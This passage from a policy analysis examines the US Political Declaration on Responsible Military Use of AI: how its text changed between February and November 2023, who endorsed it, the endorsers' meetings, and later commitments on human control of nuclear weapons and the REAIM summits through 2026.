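On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first agreement with Washington on any part of the subject, and came a year after the failed attempt. But the statement covers only the decision itself. It does not require a person to check the warning that prompts a leader to decide, so it would not have protected Petrov's role. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) argues that leaders should at least know when AI produced an assessment, and have the authority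 and time to disregard it.

Congress also adopted a narrower version of the commitment in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This covers carrying out the president's order, and would not stop the Pentagon from automating the work that informs it. The Posture Review's broader commitment covered that work too, but a new administration can change such a policy without congressional approval.

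So far the Trump administration has kept the commitment to human control. In its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, the United States again promised to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, so these remained separate national statements. The United States and China had both declined to join the declaration at the February 2026 REAIM summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

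UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which command systems that use AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put the principle into practice, a request none of the earlier texts had made. Like the February clause, the resolution accepts that AI may be used in these systems.

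In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other participants at a meeting in Italy went further by adopting the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, along with longer decision times and reviews of safeguards against unauthorised use. The declaration does not commit any state, and treaty negotiators would have to define "reckless".

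As of late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment on human control of nuclear weapons decisions, though the commitments differ in scope, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), last reviewed in July.

| State | Main public commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 working paper, Seoul Blueprint, 2026 NPT report | Informing and executing decisions |
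| United Kingdom | 2022 working paper, Seoul Blueprint | Informing and executing decisions |
| France | 2022 working paper, Seoul Blueprint | Informing and executing decisions |
| Pakistan | Seoul Blueprint | Informing and executing decisions |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
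| Russia | 2026 NPT report | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed | |

The Association says the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. An American official and a Chinese official could both truthfully say that humans control their country's nuclear weapons, but neither could tell how much the other's country relies on machines to judge warnings.

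## How other states responded and what they changed

For more than eight months, the United States was the only country publicly committed to its own declaration. Depp called this the main failing of the February text. In August 2023, a State Department official promised that the declaration would become a "launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states", but the United States had announced no endorsements by 30 October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*.

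The silence is only weak evidence that other governments disliked the text, because the State Department was consulting them about changes and few governments would sign a draft they expected to change. Kahn thought the United States had missed an opportunity by not encouraging other countries earlier to adopt policies like its own.

### Other proposals in 2023

China already had an alternative when the US launched the declaration. Its ambassador, Tan Jian, noted that Beijing had sent the United Nations two papers on regulating military AI and said the issue required "the united response of all countries", Corder reported. China could therefore say it supported regulation while declining to sign the US declaration.

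A week later, on 23 and 24 February, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica to discuss the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, and their communiqué called for a legally binding treaty. They must have planned the conference long before Jenkins spoke, so it was not a reply to her. But State Department officials had just told reporters that they wanted backers in Latin America, where governments were now publicly committing to a different goal. In March, Latin American leaders repeated the call for a treaty at a summit with Spain and Portugal.

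Treaty supporters also brought drafts to the CCW talks in Geneva. Pakistan proposed a legal instrument in March. In May, 14 states submitted a draft protocol to the convention. Nine were from Latin America, and the others included Nigeria, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) cite the draft protocol in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as an example of the demand for meaningful human control. In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

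Six American allies co-sponsored the US draft articles in Geneva in May, but none of them had publicly endorsed the declaration by then. They evidently shared the American preference for working within existing law, so their delay probably had more to do with the declaration's wording or the timing.

### What changed in the November text

The February text had twelve statements, and the November text has ten measures. The drafters deleted the nuclear clause and moved the statement on further talks into a separate list of commitments by endorsing states. The other ten statements each have a counterpart in the new text, and only one is unchanged. The drafters did not merge any statements, although Kahn describes the revision as a consolidation.

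| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles | Adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Law | Take "effective steps" so that AI is "only" used lawfully | Take "appropriate steps" so that AI is used lawfully; consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior officials | Oversee "all" high-consequence AI | Oversee high-consequence AI "effectively and appropriately" |
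| Personnel | Exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Exercise appropriate care |
| Bias | Take "deliberate steps" to minimise it | Take "proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Documentation | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Enough to make informed judgments | Enough to make informed judgments and reduce automation bias |
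| Intended uses | Explicit and well defined | Unchanged |
| Testing | Test throughout a system's life and monitor systems that keep learning | Nearly the same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Safeguards | Build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate the system | Adopt appropriate safeguards, "such as" these abilities |
| Further talks | Continue them, and include exports | Continue them, as a commitment of endorsing states |

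The most serious loss is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which was vague but was the declaration's main standard for the human role in using force. Endorsing states still agree to train people to make "context-informed judgments", and the opening paragraph still calls for a responsible human chain of command. But the measure on personnel now requires only "appropriate care", which engineers and commanders could interpret as careful testing and planning.

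Steene and Jenks do not explain the omission in their commentary on that measure. Governments that wanted to require human control may have been reluctant to adopt the Pentagon's alternative. Similar wording later gained support in Geneva, where, according to Bruun and colleagues, most states in the CCW group accepted the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" by 2025. The United States considered control and judgment useful for complying with the law but denied that the law requires them.

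The new wording on safeguards is also weaker. Under the February version, engineers had to make it possible to switch off a system that misbehaved. The November version lists this only as an example of how a state might respond. The change can be defended, because shutting down a ship's defences during an attack could be more dangerous than leaving them on. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct if something goes wrong, which they can do faster than a human controller. They also argue that safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. But under the new wording, a government can decide that a dangerous weapon needs no off switch and still claim to follow the declaration.

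The November text dropped the duty to publish principles, but this matters less than it seems. Under the February text, each state wrote its own principles, so outsiders needed to see them. Under the November text, armed forces should adopt "these principles", meaning the ones in the declaration, which are already public. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. A short press release could satisfy this promise, but it still goes further than the February version, under which endorsers were asked only to make their commitment public.

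The declaration no longer mentioned exports. The earlier mention had not really restricted sellers, but it had given endorsing states an agreed reason to raise the subject with each other.

The reference to automation bias is the most useful addition, because an army now has to train its people to resist that bias as well as teach them what the machine can do. The new sentence on protecting civilians is weaker, since states need only "consider" how AI could help. It also repeats Jenkins's argument that AI can make war less harmful, and a government could cite it as a reason to use more AI.

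Depp welcomed the new wording on documentation because it requires transparency as well as auditability. The new wording does help a state's own inspectors, but unlike the February text, it excludes everyone else. Depp interpreted the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias to mean that states should act before bias appears. A simpler explanation is that NATO's principles already used "proactive", as Steene and Jenks show, and most of the first endorsers were NATO members.

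Depp wrongly claimed that the revision "completely abandoned" the commitment to continue talks and promote the practices abroad. The revision lists both among what endorsing states "will" do, which is firmer than the "should" in the February statement. The list also allows them to refine the measures or add new ones.

The November text also changed the definitions. It replaced "taking action", the February text's example of what AI can do, with "generating recommendations". It still covers AI that controls a physical system, but it describes autonomy as a spectrum and allows for states interpreting both terms differently.

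Even apart from the nuclear clause, the November text is a little weaker than the original, because the cuts affect the human role in using force and the ability to stop a system, while the improvements mostly concern training and administration. But other governments had accepted the November text, and a slightly stricter one with a single signatory would have done less to establish a norm.

### Who endorsed it

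Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements during a visit to Britain on 1 November 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) names 31 other countries, and Steene and Jenks give a total of 32, which evidently includes the United States. By 13 November, the State Department's list had 46 countries, counting the United States. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gave a total of 47 on 22 November. The extra country may have been the Dominican Republic, which Depp names as a signatory but which is not on the 13 November list.

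The number of endorsing states, including the United States, reached 51 by 9 January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and 54 in March. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it was "almost 60" in a speech reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*.

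The list of 13 November 2023 included every NATO member at the time except Norway and Poland. Poland's absence is odd, since it had co-sponsored the American draft in Geneva. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the 2023 summit, were not among the first 31 countries and joined over the next two weeks. Outside Europe, the endorsers included Japan, Australia, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia, Libya and Malawi. No Latin American or Caribbean country was on the list.

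DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) lists Ukraine, Israel, Ethiopia, New Zealand and Panama among the later endorsers. Israel endorsed the declaration after the nuclear clause was removed, joining Britain, France and the United States as the only nuclear-armed endorsers.

China, Russia, India and Pakistan are not among the known endorsers. Analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. Depp argued that talking only to countries that already agree "does little to change behavior". Many of the first endorsers already agreed, because NATO had adopted much the same principles in 2021. The declaration would have had more effect on countries with no policy of their own, and Depp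 wanted the United States to concentrate on those in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

### Treaty supporters among the endorsers

Some governments endorsed the declaration while continuing to seek stricter rules. Austria, the clearest case, introduced a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023 and had endorsed the declaration by 13 November. Spain and Portugal had joined the Latin American leaders' call in March and were among the first 31 endorsers.

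Under the November text, endorsing states promote its measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", so a government can endorse it and still demand a treaty in Geneva.

Most of the strongest supporters of a treaty did not endorse the declaration. None of the 14 states that sponsored the draft protocol of May 2023 was on the November list of endorsers, and Panama is the only one known to have joined later. Campaigners feared that endorsing a voluntary text would weaken the case for a binding one, and these states may have feared the same.

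That fear now looks exaggerated, because endorsing the American declaration did not stop many states from asking for negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states told the CCW group that they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons. At least 21 of them had endorsed the declaration, including Austria, France, Germany and New Zealand. This evidence is limited because the statement left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and some of these governments might accept another voluntary text.

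### The endorsers' meetings

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The meeting drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) by CISSM, the university research centre that co-hosted it. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of these countries were endorsers and 14 were observers. Eight of the 54 endorsers therefore did not take part, even online.

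The participants set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on "assurance", which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on "accountability", which covered training, documentation and appropriate care. Austria, a leading treaty supporter, led the group on "oversight", which covered legal reviews, the involvement of senior officials and unintended bias. Austria's group was therefore responsible for some of the declaration's most important measures.

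Much of the meeting was about practical methods. Pentagon officials demonstrated an online toolkit for applying ethical principles to AI projects, and South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described their own policies. Participants repeatedly discussed bias in data, which could lead a system to mistake civilians for combatants. For a country with little experience of testing AI, this practical help may be more useful than the text of the declaration.

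A State Department official told Breaking Defense that preparing for the meeting had also made governments decide which of their agencies were responsible for military AI. The official wanted plenaries every year, hosted by different countries, with workshops and wargames in between. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, liked that the talks were private because governments could discuss their difficulties without campaigners or companies present. Officials may well speak more frankly in private, but the public then learns little about whether governments are keeping their promises.

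The working groups planned to report to a second plenary in 2025. The process stopped after the change of administration in Washington that year, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The article does not mention a formal withdrawal, so the United States may still nominally endorse a declaration that it no longer promotes. How quickly the process stopped shows how much it depended on American staff and money. Other endorsing states could have organised the second plenary themselves, but apparently none did.

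### American policy since 2025 and the summit in A Coruña

The Trump administration objected to international rules on military AI more generally. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on the subject, after supporting its predecessor in 2024. The administration warned of a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution was far more modest. Its main practical step was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva.

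In January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy in which it promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Just Security found that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy also allows "any lawful use" of AI. The declaration requires lawful use too, but it adds measures such as training and testing because a lawful system can still fail.

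The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 initially endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, and 40 had done so by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Roughly 60 countries had supported each of the two earlier documents. *Pathways to Action* was also the first that neither the United States nor China signed.

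The document sets out 20 non-binding principles. Its supporters affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, rigorous testing, risk assessments and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight where security permits. Much of this resembles the declaration the United States promoted two years earlier. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* names Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories, and all seven had also endorsed the US declaration.

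Delegates told Dawn's Reuters correspondent that the number was low partly because some governments hesitated to sign joint statements while relations between the United States and Europe were uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept any.

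Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the trouble was mainly diplomatic, support could recover when relations improve. If governments dislike concrete commitments, the organisers will have to choose between a weaker document and fewer signatures. The November text had avoided this problem by leaving most of the details to each state.

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn proposed that REAIM take over some of the declaration's work on helping countries use AI safely. Michael Horowitz had promoted the declaration as a Pentagon official. He and Kahn argued that the middle powers that founded REAIM should continue regardless of how much the United States and China take part. This seems feasible for training and testing, where countries can learn from each other without a superpower, but it would do less to reassure governments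 about American or Chinese weapons. RSIS noted that the summit had ended without any sign of whether there would be another.

Washington's position softened somewhat later in the year. The June memorandum that ordered faster military adoption of AI also accepted the need for oversight of autonomous weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the memorandum barred companies from disabling AI models the armed forces had already deployed. This ban does not contradict the declaration's measure on safeguards, which concerns a state's own ability to shut a system down.

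In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If his description is accurate, they went further than Biden and Xi, who referred only to nuclear weapons in 2024. But "involve" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision. The Declaration's November 2023 text at least asks armed forces to train that officer to question the list.
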